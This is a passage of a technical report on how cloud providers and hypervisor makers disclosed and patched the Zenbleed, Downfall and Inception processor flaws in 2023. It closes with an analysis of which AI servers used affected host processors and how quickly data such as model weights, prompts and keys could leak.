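Google had a head start on Zenbleed because Ormandy worked in Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, and Google had tested AMD's server microcode two months before the announcement. Wiz thought AMD's early release of the patches had probably caught other cloud providers unprepared.

In a security blog post on 8 August, Google (2023) credited its researchers with finding Downfall as well. Moghimi had done the work at the University of California San Diego, so he had presumably moved to Google by then. Google also said in the post that it had worked with other companies to develop and deploy fixes.

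Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* contain four entries on the three flaws:

| Bulletin | Subject | Published | Revised | Google's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCP-2023-020 | Zenbleed | 24 July 2023 | 26 July 2023 | High |
| GCP-2023-023 | Inception | 8 August 2023 | No revision listed | Moderate |
| GCP-2023-024 | Downfall | 8 August 2023 | 10 August 2023 and 4 June 2024 | High |
| GCP-2023-025 | Downfall in VMware Engine | 8 August 2023 | No revision listed | High |

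Google rated Zenbleed high severity, AMD had rated it medium, and Wiz considered it a low risk in cloud environments because an attacker would first need to run code on an affected machine. Wiz also expected providers to patch quickly.

On the day of Ormandy's announcement, Google said that it had applied the fixes "to its server fleet", including the servers for its cloud. Its tests had found no effect on performance. Google revised its statement two days later without explaining what it had changed. AWS's revision changed "in progress" to "already fixed", but Google's is unlikely to have done the same, because Wiz had also reported that Google had patched all its hosts.

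Google made a similar statement about Inception on 8 August. It said it had already applied fixes to its servers, including those of Compute Engine, its service for renting virtual machines. Unlike AWS, Google also told customers who run untrusted code inside a virtual machine to consider the protections in their operating system and to ask its maker for details.

Google seems to have chosen the word "already" deliberately. When it announced two other Intel flaws in August 2025, it told Compute Engine customers that it would update their systems later, during planned maintenance.

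Google published its statements on Zenbleed, Downfall and Inception only on the general page, so a customer who checked only Compute Engine's own security bulletin page could have missed them. Google describes that page as the place for all Compute Engine bulletins, but in September 2026 it still had no entry for any of the three flaws. It did list other AMD flaws, including one made public in November 2023 and a Zen 2 flaw from May 2026.

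### Google products that waited longer for the Downfall fix

Google's statement on Downfall was more qualified. It had applied "all available patches" to its cloud servers, including Compute Engine, but five products still needed updates from partners and vendors:

- Google Cloud VMware Engine, which runs customers' VMware systems on Google's servers
- Google Distributed Cloud Hosted and Google Distributed Cloud Edge, which run Google's cloud software outside its usual data centres
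- Google Cloud Bare Metal Solution, which provides servers without Google's hypervisor
- Evolved Packet Core, which handles data traffic in mobile networks

Google promised to fix these products when the patches became available. On 4 June 2024, 301 days after the first notice, it revised the bulletin to say that it had updated the two Distributed Cloud products. It may have installed the updates some time earlier.

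The completion dates for the other three products, VMware Engine, Bare Metal Solution and Evolved Packet Core, are unknown. Google called the two Distributed Cloud products "missing", which might mean they were the last ones outstanding. But it left the original list of five in place and never separately reported finishing the other three.

Google also published a separate bulletin for VMware Engine, the clearest statement by any of the four providers that patching was still in progress. Google acknowledged that the product's servers used the affected processors. It expected to install the patches "in the next several weeks" and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

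Google argued that the delay didn't add to customers' risk, because each of these servers has only one customer. That is a good argument about the risk of theft by another customer, but it doesn't cover a customer who needs to protect its own virtual machines from each other, for example because one of them runs code from outside the company.

In the revision of 10 August 2023, Google added a version number for ChromeOS, which runs on its Chromebook laptops rather than its cloud servers. Chromebooks had received Intel's fix automatically, but Google advised customers who had held theirs on an older release to consider moving to a newer one.

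### Microsoft answers a question about Azure

Microsoft's most detailed public statement on Azure's hosts was a reply to a customer. Hoyer (2023) posted *When will the Azure DC\*s machines with SGX get a firmware update* on Microsoft's question site on 10 August. SGX is the Intel feature that protects enclaves. A Microsoft employee replied on 14 August, six days after Downfall became public.

The employee wrote that Microsoft had "rolled out updates to our cloud infrastructure to patch this vulnerability". The flaw had affected certain virtual machines on Skylake, Cascade Lake and Ice Lake processors. Most customers had received the fix in the background and didn't need to do anything.

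The exception was a small group of customers who had used Azure's maintenance settings to suspend updates and had to take further steps to get the fix. Microsoft had sent them instructions (tracking number RKRB-VT0) through Service Health, the part of the Azure portal that shows customers notices about their own resources. Microsoft can override such settings when a security problem seriously endangers the platform, but it apparently chose not to here.

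Microsoft said it had already fixed most of Azure and would complete the work by 14 August at the latest. SecurityWeek's *Companies Respond to 'Downfall' Intel CPU Vulnerability* gave the same account.

The reply didn't answer Hoyer's question. The employee didn't mention SGX or firmware, although Intel recommended installing the fix through firmware on servers that use SGX. Azure's ordinary virtual machines might have been safe while its SGX machines still needed a firmware update.

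The employee also said the update would not have caused "service interruption or performance degradation" for most customers. This may refer only to the installation. If it refers to the fix itself, it can't be true for programs that use gather instructions heavily, some of which lost a third of their speed in Larabel's tests. Neither Microsoft nor the other two providers told customers in these notices whether they could turn the protection off, although Intel had advised cloud customers to ask their provider.

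### Why Microsoft's silence proves little

Searches of Microsoft's current pages found no statement about Azure's hosts for Zenbleed or Inception, though archived copies might contain one. Wiz noted during the first week that Azure hadn't yet published a bulletin on Zenbleed. Azure did use the affected chips, and Wiz identified three machine families that could run on them (HBv2, Da_v3 and Ea_v3).

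Microsoft may have told affected customers about the flaws privately. In *Understanding service health communications for Azure vulnerabilities*, it says that it sends notices only to customers who have vulnerable resources or need to act. The notices appear in the Azure portal, usually under a title that begins with "[Action Required]", and normally only people with access to the affected account can read them.

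If Microsoft had fixed all its Zen 2 hosts itself, it might have had no reason under this policy to notify anyone. Even when Microsoft did send a notice, the public might see little of it. The Downfall notice, for example, went to a small group of customers, and its tracking number became known through the public reply to Hoyer.

Azure also has a general page on processor flaws, where Microsoft says it has "deployed mitigations across all our cloud services" and that attackers can't use "these vulnerabilities" against other customers on the same infrastructure. In May 2024 the page listed none of the three flaws from 2023, so the assurance doesn't clearly cover them.

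The omission probably reflects poor upkeep of the page. The page still listed CVE-2022-23816, a number for an older AMD flaw. Another Microsoft team had removed that number from the Windows Server guidance on 8 August 2023 because nobody was using it. The page was at least nine months out of date on this point, so it is weak evidence about the state of Azure's hosts.

### What Microsoft told Windows users

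Microsoft published much more about Windows than about Azure. Its Windows guidance helps people who manage their own computers and Azure customers who run Windows in virtual machines, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft had fixed the hosts that run those virtual machines.

Microsoft published support article KB5029778 on Downfall. According to gHacks' *Microsoft publishes mitigation instructions for Downfall vulnerability in Windows*, Microsoft listed all supported versions of Windows 10 and 11, as well as Windows Server 2019 and 2022, as affected. The support article explained how to install the protection and, at first, how to turn it off.

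Microsoft calls Inception "AMD CPU Return Address Predictor". Its guidance on the flaw for Windows on personal computers is dated 8 August. Guidance for Windows Server followed on 9 August, with a section on the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. The server guidance also covers Azure Stack HCI. Despite its name, companies install this product on their own hardware, so the guidance isn't a statement about Microsoft's cloud.

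Microsoft published its advice on Zenbleed later, on 8 September. Reisner (2023), in *Hardware & Firmware Assessment to identify devices with AMD processors*, explained how customers of Microsoft's Defender security software could find devices with the flaw. For the fix, Reisner passed on AMD's advice, which only Microsoft could carry out for a shared host in Azure.

### Oracle's cloud and Oracle Linux

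Oracle runs a cloud and also makes Oracle Linux, which customers can use in that cloud, in another provider's cloud or on their own servers. An Oracle Linux update with new microcode would show that Oracle had made the fix available to administrators, but not when Oracle had installed it on its own hosts.

Moghimi collected links to 22 notices and articles about Downfall, including bulletins from AWS, Google and the French provider OVHcloud, but nothing from Oracle. SecurityWeek's article on responses to Downfall covers four other clouds and five versions of Linux, but doesn't mention Oracle's cloud or Oracle Linux.

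Oracle may have made a statement even though neither list includes one. Moghimi's list also has no link to Microsoft, which did make a statement. Both lists cover only Downfall, and neither is presented as complete. Oracle's own notices for its cloud and Oracle Linux could show whether it responded to each of the three flaws, but they have not yet been searched.

### The statements compared

The table gives the date of each notice, in 2023 unless marked otherwise. "None found" means that searches of the provider's current pages found no statement about its hosts. Archived pages have not been checked. Where the table says "Not searched", Oracle may or may not have published something.

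| Provider | Flaw | Date | Statement about hosts | What customers had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Zenbleed | First notice by about 26 July, revised 28 July | In progress, then already fixed; no risk between guests because of Nitro | Nothing |
| AWS | Downfall | 8 August | Customers not affected, thanks to protections already in place | Nothing |
| AWS | Inception | 8 August | Customers not affected, thanks to protections already in place | Nothing |
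| Microsoft Azure | Zenbleed | None found | None found | None found |
| Microsoft Azure | Downfall | 14 August | Already fixed, except for some customers who had suspended updates | Nothing for most; customers who had suspended updates had to apply the fix |
| Microsoft Azure | Inception | None found | None found | None found for hosts; separate Windows guidance from 8 August |
| Google Compute Engine | Zenbleed | 24 July | Already fixed | Nothing |
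| Google Compute Engine | Downfall | 8 August | Already fixed | Nothing |
| Google Compute Engine | Inception | 8 August | Already fixed | Consider operating-system protections if running untrusted code in a guest |
| Five other Google products | Downfall | 8 August | In progress; two fixed by 4 June 2024 | Nothing |
| Oracle's cloud | All three | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Oracle Linux | All three | Not searched | Does not apply | Not searched |

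## What smaller clouds and hypervisor makers published

Smaller clouds usually use someone else's hypervisor, commonly Xen, VMware's ESXi (now called ESX) or KVM, which is part of Linux. They often have to wait for the hypervisor's supplier, the chip maker and a Linux distribution to publish their parts of a fix. Even so, at least two small clouds fixed Zenbleed on all their affected hosts within hours of Ormandy's announcement.

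### Xen's three advisories

Xen published its Zenbleed advisory, XSA-433, at 16:00 UTC on 24 July. It included a patch that sets the control bit, but administrators had to get the microcode from their operating system's maker. Xen Project's announcement index, *xen-announce* (2023), lists a second version of the advisory on 26 July and a third on 31 July, when the project corrected its faulty patch.

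On 8 August, Xen released two security advisories, XSA-434 on Inception and XSA-435 on Downfall. Neither came with microcode. Xen wrote that AMD and Intel "are producing" the updates, though Intel's would cover most rather than all of the affected chips. Four new versions of Xen, from 4.14.6 to 4.17.2, contained the fixes for both flaws. Administrators could get the source code at once, but the usual download packages were to follow "in due course".

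On 14 November, 98 days after the disclosure, Xen announced that its Inception fix needed another repair. The protection was not fully effective because the developers had wrongly believed that it always ran with interrupts turned off. This fault was separate from the logic error that kept Xen from applying the barrier properly.

### Who knew before the public did

Xen's developers had known about Downfall for months. Cooper wrote the Xen patch on 4 January 2023, 216 days before the disclosure and just over four months after Moghimi reported the flaw to Intel. The earliest dated evidence of similar work on Linux is from July.

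Clouds that used Xen probably didn't receive the three summer advisories early. Xen sometimes sends an advisory privately to selected companies before publishing it, and it seems to have done this in November, because that advisory was already in its second version when it became public. The summer advisories were all still in their first version.

A cloud could also learn of a flaw from the chip maker. AMD told DigitalOcean, a mid-sized American cloud, about a different flaw (CVE-2021-26339) some weeks before DigitalOcean announced that it had fixed the problem. AMD also supplied the microcode, and DigitalOcean used live migration to empty its hosts before restarting them. It is unclear whether AMD gave DigitalOcean the same help in 2023.

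Oxide (2023), which makes servers for companies that run their own cloud, announced on 8 August that Inception affected its machines. It was still reviewing AMD's guidance and waiting for the research paper, which it expected the next day. Oxide may have had early notice of Inception and still not been ready. It cited AMD's security notice by number, AMD-SN-7005, and AMD had sent partners a notice of this kind about Zenbleed during the embargo.

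### Products built on Xen, and VMware

Many companies use Xen through a product that contains it. XCP-ng's *July 2023 Security Update* (2023), dated 27 July, offered AMD's Zenbleed microcode and told administrators to restart their hosts. The microcode alone didn't require a restart, but the update also contained small improvements to Xen, which may explain the instruction. Citrix released the microcode as a hotfix for its own hypervisor and announced it in an undated notice.

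Linux distributions that package Xen released patches at different speeds. Fedora added the Zenbleed patch on 26 July, a correction to that patch on 31 July, and the fixes for Inception and Downfall in a later update. On 28 August, SUSE (2023) published an update for one of its Xen packages that addressed all three flaws, 35 days after Zenbleed became public and 20 days after the other two did.

VMware said its hypervisors didn't need a patch for Downfall and told affected organisations to ask their hardware vendor for new firmware. Companies that followed this advice had to wait for the server's manufacturer, while Linux and Xen users could load the microcode themselves.

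VMware's position on the AMD flaws is less clear. VMware Tanzu's *USN-6244-1* (2023), dated 2 August, passed Ubuntu's Zenbleed update on to users of Tanzu, VMware's products for running containers. The notice doesn't cover ESXi, and no VMware statement about ESXi has turned up for either Zenbleed or Inception.

### Linux and the wait for Ubuntu's kernel

The Linux developers released their Zenbleed fix on 24 July and their Downfall and Inception fixes on 8 August. Garloff and Pataky (2023), in *New CPU leaks (August 2023)*, list the versions that contain them:

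| Flaw | Linux 5.15 | Linux 6.1 | Linux 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenbleed | 5.15.122 | 6.1.41 | 6.4.6 |
| Downfall and Inception | 5.15.125 | 6.1.44 | 6.4.9 |

Many providers wait for their distribution to adapt and test these versions before installing them. For Zenbleed, Ubuntu released AMD's microcode on 25 July but didn't release the first kernel with the fix until 29 August, 36 days after the announcement. Sandecki (2023), writing for Ubuntu, explained that Ubuntu maintains several variants of the kernel for different hardware and has to test each one separately. Ubuntu also combines many fixes in one kernel release, which adds to the testing. In the meantime, it published instructions for setting the control bit by hand.

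This delay did little harm to Rome servers, because the microcode was enough to protect them. The wait for the Inception fix was more serious, because protecting a host against Inception takes new software as well as any new microcode. On 28 August, 20 days after the disclosure, Garloff and Pataky found that the current Ubuntu 22.04 kernel still didn't seem to include the fix. A provider using that kernel on AMD hosts would have had to build its own kernel or wait.

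Garloff and Pataky believed the same kernel already contained the Zenbleed fix, which conflicts with Sandecki's date. Ubuntu's tracker still listed that fix as pending, so Sandecki is probably right.

For Downfall, Red Hat told users to install microcode package 20230808 or later. The number is the date of the disclosure, but it may refer to Intel's microcode release rather than Red Hat's.

Garloff and Pataky wrote for Sovereign Cloud Stack, a publicly funded project that develops open-source software and standards for cloud providers. The project's standard requires providers to install a fix within a month of the fix's release. Those that don't commit to this must add "i", for "insecure", to the names of their machine types. For Zenbleed, a month from the Linux release would have ended on 24 August. Ubuntu's kernel wasn't ready until five days later, but providers with Rome servers could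 meet the deadline by installing the microcode.

The rule doesn't show when providers finished. On 29 August, Garloff and Pataky told customers to expect restarts soon from any provider that hadn't yet done them. They warned that the Linux fix for Inception could slow programs that read and write a lot of data by more than 20 per cent, though it hardly affected programs that mostly calculate.

### How cloudscale.ch fixed Zenbleed in one evening

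The best-documented rollout was by cloudscale.ch, a Swiss cloud provider that mainly used AMD processors. One of its customers, VSHN (2023), which manages other companies' systems, published its own account of the evening rollout.

VSHN's security team received an alert about Zenbleed at around 21:15 Swiss time on 24 July, a little over three hours after Xen published its advisory. VSHN formed a response group and brought cloudscale.ch into a call. They considered moving VSHN's customers to dedicated hosts, which would have separated them from other customers' programs but left the flaw in place. At around 22:00, cloudscale.ch decided to install the new microcode instead.

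The provider describes its side in cloudscale.ch's *Mitigation of CVE-2023-20593 (Zenbleed)* (2023):

1. Its engineers ran Ormandy's demonstration program and confirmed that their servers had the flaw.
2. They compared a BIOS update, the control bit and a microcode update. They tested the last two in their laboratory, because neither would interrupt running servers.
3. They chose the microcode because they expected the control bit to slow the servers considerably.
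4. With the microcode installed in the laboratory, the demonstration program no longer worked and the machines remained stable. The company's other tests also passed.
5. They updated a few individual hosts and then the rest in batches.
6. They finished the last host at 01:33 on 25 July. VSHN gives the time as 01:34.

The response took about four and a quarter hours from VSHN's alert. The last host stayed exposed for at least seven and a half hours after Xen's advisory. VSHN handed the monitoring to its team in Canada, where it was still afternoon or evening, and the team found no loss of service quality. VSHN's tests also showed that the flaw was gone.

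To patch Zenbleed quickly, cloudscale.ch skipped some of its usual precautions. It normally gives customers two weeks' notice of maintenance and works on its two locations on different days, but this time it gave no notice and updated both at once. It also loaded the microcode on running hosts, a method that Linux developers discourage. A few hours of testing could reveal a common fault but would probably miss a rare one, and a bad update could have disrupted both locations. The update succeeded, perhaps partly because the Zenbleed fix was small. Neither company says how many hosts it updated, so the rollout is hard to compare with one at a much larger provider.

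### Other fast repairs

UpCloud, a cloud provider based in Finland, finished at about the same time. Ruostemaa (2023) reported in *The discovery and mitigation of AMD Zen CPU vulnerability aka Zenbleed* that the company had updated all its affected servers while they were running by the end of 24 July UTC, or 2 am on 25 July in Switzerland. The flaw potentially affected most of UpCloud's servers. The company's tests found no harm to overall performance, and customers didn't need to do anything.

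Ruostemaa wrote that UpCloud had installed AMD's microcode, but described a fix that turns off a processor feature through a control setting, which sounds more like the control bit than the microcode. Ruostemaa also acknowledged that Zenbleed could expose data from "neighboring Cloud Servers", which AWS had ruled out for its own guests.

The day after the disclosure, the Swedish web host Oderland announced in *Information about the AMD Zen vulnerability (“Zenbleed”)* that its servers had the patch.

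The web host GoDaddy reported a similarly fast response to Downfall. Diekelman explains in *CPU Vulnerability Management at GoDaddy* that the company first had to work out which of its thousands of servers had affected chips. It tested Intel's microcode on a few servers while its engineers wrote the software for a wider rollout. GoDaddy normally waits for each Linux distribution to package an update, but this time it sent the microcode straight to the servers. It protected every server running customers' programs "within hours of the public disclosure".

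Intel and AMD had rated Downfall and Zenbleed as medium risks, but GoDaddy treated both as critical because its customers often share hardware. It measured a negligible slowdown from the Downfall fix, but Diekelman estimates that such fixes had together reduced the performance of GoDaddy's servers by 25 per cent over the previous five years. The company made up for this by spreading customers differently across its servers and buying newer processors.

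All these accounts come from providers that had good news to report, and providers that were slower to respond had less reason to publish.

### Notices without a completion date

Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network that delivers and protects websites, published its Zenbleed notice on the day of the announcement. It said it was installing AMD's microcode on all its affected servers and that its network would "soon be protected". It didn't say when it expected to finish or whether the servers had to restart.

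Akamai, which owns Linode, said in an undated notice that it had fixed its affected hosts. It also suggested that customers on Zen 2 machines might want to replace their passwords, encryption keys and other secrets. This was more cautious than the advice from AWS and Google, which had told customers they didn't need to do anything about Zenbleed, because a fix doesn't protect a key that somebody has already stolen.

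Cloudflare, UpCloud and Akamai all said they had seen no evidence of attacks. This is only mildly reassuring, since Ormandy knew of no reliable way to detect an attack.

The German provider IONOS Cloud wrote that it had "already initiated the required steps" against Downfall and was still investigating the risk to its products. It promised updates but didn't state on its page whether it had finished the work.

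### OVHcloud's dated record

OVHcloud, the large French provider, published a page for each flaw and added dated entries as its work progressed. The most detailed is OVHcloud's *Mitigate the Downfall Vulnerability on a Dedicated Server* (2023):

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10 August 2023 | More bare-metal models listed as affected |
| 11 August 2023 | Public Cloud and Cloud Web fully fixed |
| 16 August 2023 | Servers running Nutanix, another company's cloud software, fully fixed |
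| 21 August 2023 | More bare-metal models listed as affected |
| 1 May 2024 | Update of VMware hosts to newer ESXi versions still in progress |

OVHcloud fixed its Public Cloud, where customers rent virtual machines, within three days of the disclosure. It monitored performance and saw no serious loss. It still hadn't finished fixing its VMware hosts after 267 days. VMware had said that Downfall needed no hypervisor patch, so OVHcloud may have wanted the newer ESXi versions for the microcode they can include. Fixes for Google's VMware product also came later than those for its ordinary virtual machines.

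OVHcloud described its Public Cloud as "not impacted" by the AMD flaws Zenbleed (*CVE-2023-20593/Zenbleed*) and Inception (*Mitigate the Inception Vulnerability on a Dedicated Server*, 2023), but didn't explain why. Inception affected every EPYC generation then available, so the simplest explanation is that the Public Cloud ran on Intel processors.

### What bare-metal customers had to do

OVHcloud left much of the patching to customers who rented whole servers. It listed 15 bare-metal server ranges as potentially affected by Zenbleed, 26 by Inception and dozens by Downfall. Customers could install new microcode or a new kernel through their operating system, or restart through OVHcloud's network boot system, which loaded the new microcode before starting the server from its own disk.

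On 22 August, OVHcloud updated *Mitigate the Zenbleed Vulnerability on a Dedicated Server* (2023) to include the limits of the network route. The server needed a public internet address and UEFI, the modern form of the BIOS. The route also didn't work for Ryzen chips, because AMD had supplied separate microcode only for EPYC. A customer who had restarted an older server this way before 22 August might have wrongly believed it was safe.

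OVHcloud's advice on Inception was also confusing. The company told customers with Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers that full protection required both a new kernel and new microcode, then added that the kernel "would be enough" without the microcode. According to the Linux developers, the new kernel alone may not stop programs from attacking each other, which matters to a customer who hosts several clients on one server.

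Equinix and Hivelocity also rented out bare-metal servers and left customers to act. The week Zenbleed was announced, Equinix said in *An Update On the AMD Zen 2 CPU Vulnerability* that it was waiting for firmware from its hardware vendors. Until the firmware arrived, customers could start their servers with an updated operating system or set the control bit by hand. OVHcloud advised its customers against setting the bit by hand because it thought this might be risky.

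Hivelocity wrote its undated notice after a customer asked about Zenbleed. It directed Ubuntu and Debian users to the microcode packages and explained how to test a server with Ormandy's program. The company was also working with the server maker Supermicro on a BIOS update.

Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7008*, also undated, said that the company had created the new BIOS but was still testing it, and that all its affected boards would need the update. Owners who relied on that statement could have waited months, although microcode already available through Linux fixed the flaw on Rome servers.

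OVHcloud recommended checking the result with spectre-meltdown-checker, a free Linux program that its staff had developed. It works on a bare-metal server or a host. Garloff and Pataky warn that inside a virtual machine it can't fully determine whether the hypervisor protects guests from each other.

### GPU clouds and other gaps

We have not yet searched the notices and status pages of Hetzner, IBM Cloud, Fly.io, or the GPU clouds CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe, which rent out servers mainly for AI work. Any of these six companies may have published a prompt and detailed account. It is also unclear what DigitalOcean and Vultr published about the three flaws.

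### The providers compared

Dates are in 2023 unless marked otherwise. "Not stated" means that the provider's notice doesn't give the information.

| Provider | Flaw | Date of notice | Kind of statement | Restart needed | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cloudscale.ch | Zenbleed | 26 July | Already fixed | No | 25 July, 01:33 Swiss time |
| UpCloud | Zenbleed | 25 July | Already fixed | No | By the end of 24 July UTC |
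| Oderland | Zenbleed | 25 July | Already fixed | Not stated | By 25 July |
| Cloudflare | Zenbleed | 24 July | In progress | Not stated | Not stated |
| Akamai (Linode) | Zenbleed | Undated | Already fixed | Not stated | Not stated |
| GoDaddy | Downfall | August | Already fixed | Not stated | Within hours of the disclosure |
| IONOS Cloud | Downfall | Undated | In progress | Not stated | Not stated |
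| OVHcloud Public Cloud | Downfall | 11 August | Already fixed | Not stated | By 11 August |
| OVHcloud VMware hosts | Downfall | Last entry 1 May 2024 | In progress | Not stated | Not stated |
| OVHcloud Public Cloud | Zenbleed and Inception | Revised 22 August | Not affected | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| OVHcloud bare metal | All three | Revised 22 August | Customer has to act | Yes, by the recommended routes | Depends on the customer |
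| Equinix bare metal | Zenbleed | Week of 24 July | Customer has to act; firmware in progress | Not with the control bit | Depends on the customer |
| Hivelocity bare metal | Zenbleed | Undated | Customer has to act; firmware in progress | Not stated | Depends on the customer |
| DigitalOcean, Vultr | All three | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe, Hetzner, IBM Cloud, Fly.io | All three | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |

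## Which AI servers were affected, and what could leak from them

GPUs do most of the arithmetic in an AI server, but one or two ordinary processors run the operating system, handle network connections and send the GPUs their work. These host processors are the same kinds of AMD and Intel chips used in other servers, so they had the same flaws.

### The processors behind the GPUs

The table covers 12 types of AI server from the period. Of these, 11 had at least one of the three flaws.

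| AI server | AI chips | Host processor | Zenbleed | Downfall | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX A100 | 8 A100 | Two AMD EPYC 7742 (Rome) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Azure ND A100 v4 | 8 A100 | AMD EPYC 7V12 (Rome) | Yes | No | Yes |
| AWS G5 | 1, 4 or 8 A10G | AMD EPYC 7R32 (Rome) | Yes | No | Yes |
| AWS P5 | 8 H100 | AMD EPYC 7R13 (Milan) | No | No | Yes |
| Azure NC A100 v4 | Up to 4 A100 | AMD EPYC 7V13 (Milan) | No | No | Yes |
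| AWS Inf2 | 1, 6 or 12 Inferentia2 | AMD EPYC 7R13 (Milan) | No | No | Yes |
| AWS P4d | 8 A100 | Intel Xeon 8275CL (Cascade Lake) | No | Yes | No |
| AWS G4dn | 1, 4 or 8 T4 | Intel Xeon 8259 (Cascade Lake) | No | Yes | No |
| Google A2 | 1 to 16 A100 | Intel Cascade Lake | No | Yes | No |
| Google G2 | 1 to 8 L4 | Intel Cascade Lake | No | Yes | No |
| AWS Trn1 | 1 or 16 Trainium | Intel Xeon 8375C (Ice Lake) | No | Yes | No |
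| Google A3 | 1 to 8 H100 | Intel Sapphire Rapids | No | No | No |

The processor names come from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google Cloud documentation and from AWS's *Specifications for Amazon EC2 accelerated computing instances*. These documents describe the machines as they are now, but a cloud machine type usually keeps the processor it started with. The table doesn't show how many of each server were in use, so we can't use it to work out what share of AI work ran on flawed processors.

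The older DGX A100 uses AMD's Rome processors, which had both Inception and Zenbleed, the flaw that leaked data fastest. AWS's P5, which has H100 GPUs, uses Milan processors. These have the Zen 3 design, and the Inception researchers never completed an attack on it. The P5 was therefore much less exposed than the DGX A100, although both needed a fix for Inception.

None of the three flaws affected Google's A3 or Nvidia's DGX H100, because both use the same newer generation of Intel processor. The DGX H100 has two Xeon Platinum 8480C processors.

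Owners of servers with Rome, the second generation of EPYC, could easily have overlooked Inception. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7005* lists only the third generation, Milan, and the fourth, while GCVE also lists the first two. Supermicro's bulletin announced BIOS updates, and the older chips didn't need new microcode. They still needed a patched operating system or hypervisor, which an owner who read only that bulletin might not have installed.

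Azure's ND A100 v4 may have been safe from the published Inception attack for another reason. Microsoft lists 96 virtual processors and 96 physical cores, which suggests that customers get one thread per core. On Rome, the attack works only when both threads of a core are busy. Running one thread per core wouldn't have stopped Zenbleed, which doesn't need a second thread.

### What the host processor handles

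A training job starts by logging in to the storage that holds its data. The host processor decrypts the data as it arrives, prepares it and puts it in main memory for the GPUs, which do the calculations. The host also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model, so that the job can resume after a failure.

When a company runs a finished model for its users, the host first loads the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. It then decrypts each user's prompt, converts it to numbers for the GPUs, turns the GPUs' output back into text and encrypts the answer.

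| Data | When the host processor handles it |
|---|---|
| Encryption keys | Whenever it encrypts or decrypts data |
| Passwords and login tokens | Whenever the job contacts storage or another protected service |
| Prompts and answers | Briefly, during each request |
| Training data | While preparing it for the GPUs |
| Weights | While loading the model or saving a checkpoint |
| Intermediate results in GPU memory | Normally never |

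A login token is a piece of text that a program sends instead of a password. A job may send the same token thousands of times, which gives an attacker many chances to steal it.

Zenbleed and Downfall mainly expose data that a core is working on. Decrypting a file of model weights moves the data through the core's vector registers, as does an ordinary memory copy. But a GPU can also fetch data from main memory itself, without passing it through those registers, so how much of a model is exposed during loading depends on how the software moves the data.

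Unlike Zenbleed and Downfall, Inception lets an attacker read main memory. Linux uses spare memory to keep copies of recently used files, so a model's weights can stay there long after they have been loaded onto the GPUs. Main memory is often large enough to hold them. For example, an eight-GPU P5 machine has 2,048 GiB of main memory and 640 GiB of GPU memory.

None of the three flaws lets an attacker read GPU memory, which Google Cloud describes as separate from the machine's main memory. Weights and intermediate results that exist only on the GPUs are therefore not directly exposed.

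GPUs can also exchange data without involving the host's cores. Azure's ND A100 v4 supports GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, so GPUs in different servers can share results during training. AWS's *Accelerated computing Amazon EC2 instance types* excludes the one-GPU version of P5 from GPUDirect RDMA support, so on that version, data for other servers has to go through main memory.

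### How long a theft would take

The shortest possible time to steal data from one core is the amount of data divided by the leak rate. The table gives this time for a terabyte of weights (a trillion bytes) and for a 32-byte encryption key.

| Attack | Bytes per second | Terabyte of weights | 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenbleed, if "kb" means kilobytes | 30,000 | 386 days | 0.001 seconds |
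| Zenbleed, if "kb" means kilobits | 3,750 | 8.5 years | 0.009 seconds |
| Downfall on Cascade Lake | 2,570 | 12 years | 0.01 seconds |
| Inception on Zen 2 | 126 | 250 years | 0.3 seconds |
| Inception on Zen 4 | 39 | 810 years | 0.8 seconds |

Sophos puts the higher Zenbleed rate at 3 GB a day, rounded up from 2.6 GB. The Zen 4 figure comes from a desktop chip, and none of the AI servers in the first table had a Zen 4 processor.

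These times assume that the attacker receives only the wanted data, continuously and without errors or repeats, so real attacks are slower. In Moghimi's Downfall experiment, the attacker collected data for ten seconds to find an encryption key, about 800 times the table's figure for a Cascade Lake server. The Inception researchers needed almost 12 minutes to find a scrambled password on a Zen 2 server. They spent most of that time searching for the password, which would itself leak in a second or two.

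The table understates how fast an attacker could collect data, because it counts only one core. Ormandy's rate is per core, and a DGX A100 has 128 cores. If the attacker's program ran on every core and collected only weights, a terabyte would take three days at the higher rate and 24 days at the lower one.

But the weights pass through the cores only while the server loads the model, not for three days. Suppose a server with 96 cores loads a one-terabyte model in ten minutes. At the higher Zenbleed rate, an attacker on all the cores could collect at most 1.7 GB in that time, less than 0.2 per cent of the model. To get more, the attacker would have to wait for the server to load the model again, and would then catch many of the same pieces.

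These repeats would make collection take longer than the table shows. A terabyte contains 62.5 billion fragments of 16 bytes, the size that Zenbleed leaks. If each leaked fragment were chosen at random, collecting 90 per cent of them would take 2.3 times as long as in the table. Collecting all of them would take about 25 times as long, or 26 years from one core at the higher rate.

The attacker would also have to put the fragments in order. With two bytes per weight, a fragment contains eight weights and nothing to show where they belong in the model. An attacker can match pieces of text by their meaning, but weights look almost random. I think this makes stealing a large model through Zenbleed practically impossible, even for an attacker who has years to try.

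Smaller models would be less secure if the ordering problem could be solved. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB, which would leak from one core in a little over five days at the higher rate. Companies also adapt existing models with methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. If these took up 100 MB, they would leak in 56 minutes at the same rate. Inception avoids the ordering problem because the attacker chooses which memory to read, but leaking even 100 MB would take nine days on Zen 2.

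Prompts are short and much easier to recognise. A 500-word prompt is about 3,000 bytes, which would take a tenth of a second to leak at the higher Zenbleed rate. But prompts are hard to catch because the host handles each one only briefly. An attacker on a busy server would probably get scraps of many people's conversations rather than one complete conversation. Those scraps could still contain names, medical details or passwords.

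The most serious danger to a large model is that an attacker could steal a key or token to the storage that holds its weights, then download them. At 10 gigabits per second, a terabyte takes about 13 minutes. The owner can make this harder by using tokens that expire quickly or work only from certain machines, and by watching for unusually large downloads.

### Do large GPU machines have neighbours?

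Other customers probably can't steal data from the training of large models, because the largest AI machines very likely fill a whole server. AWS sells P4d in only one size, with eight A100s and 48 cores, and Azure's ND A100 v4 also comes with eight. That these machines fill their servers is an inference, because it isn't stated in the specifications.

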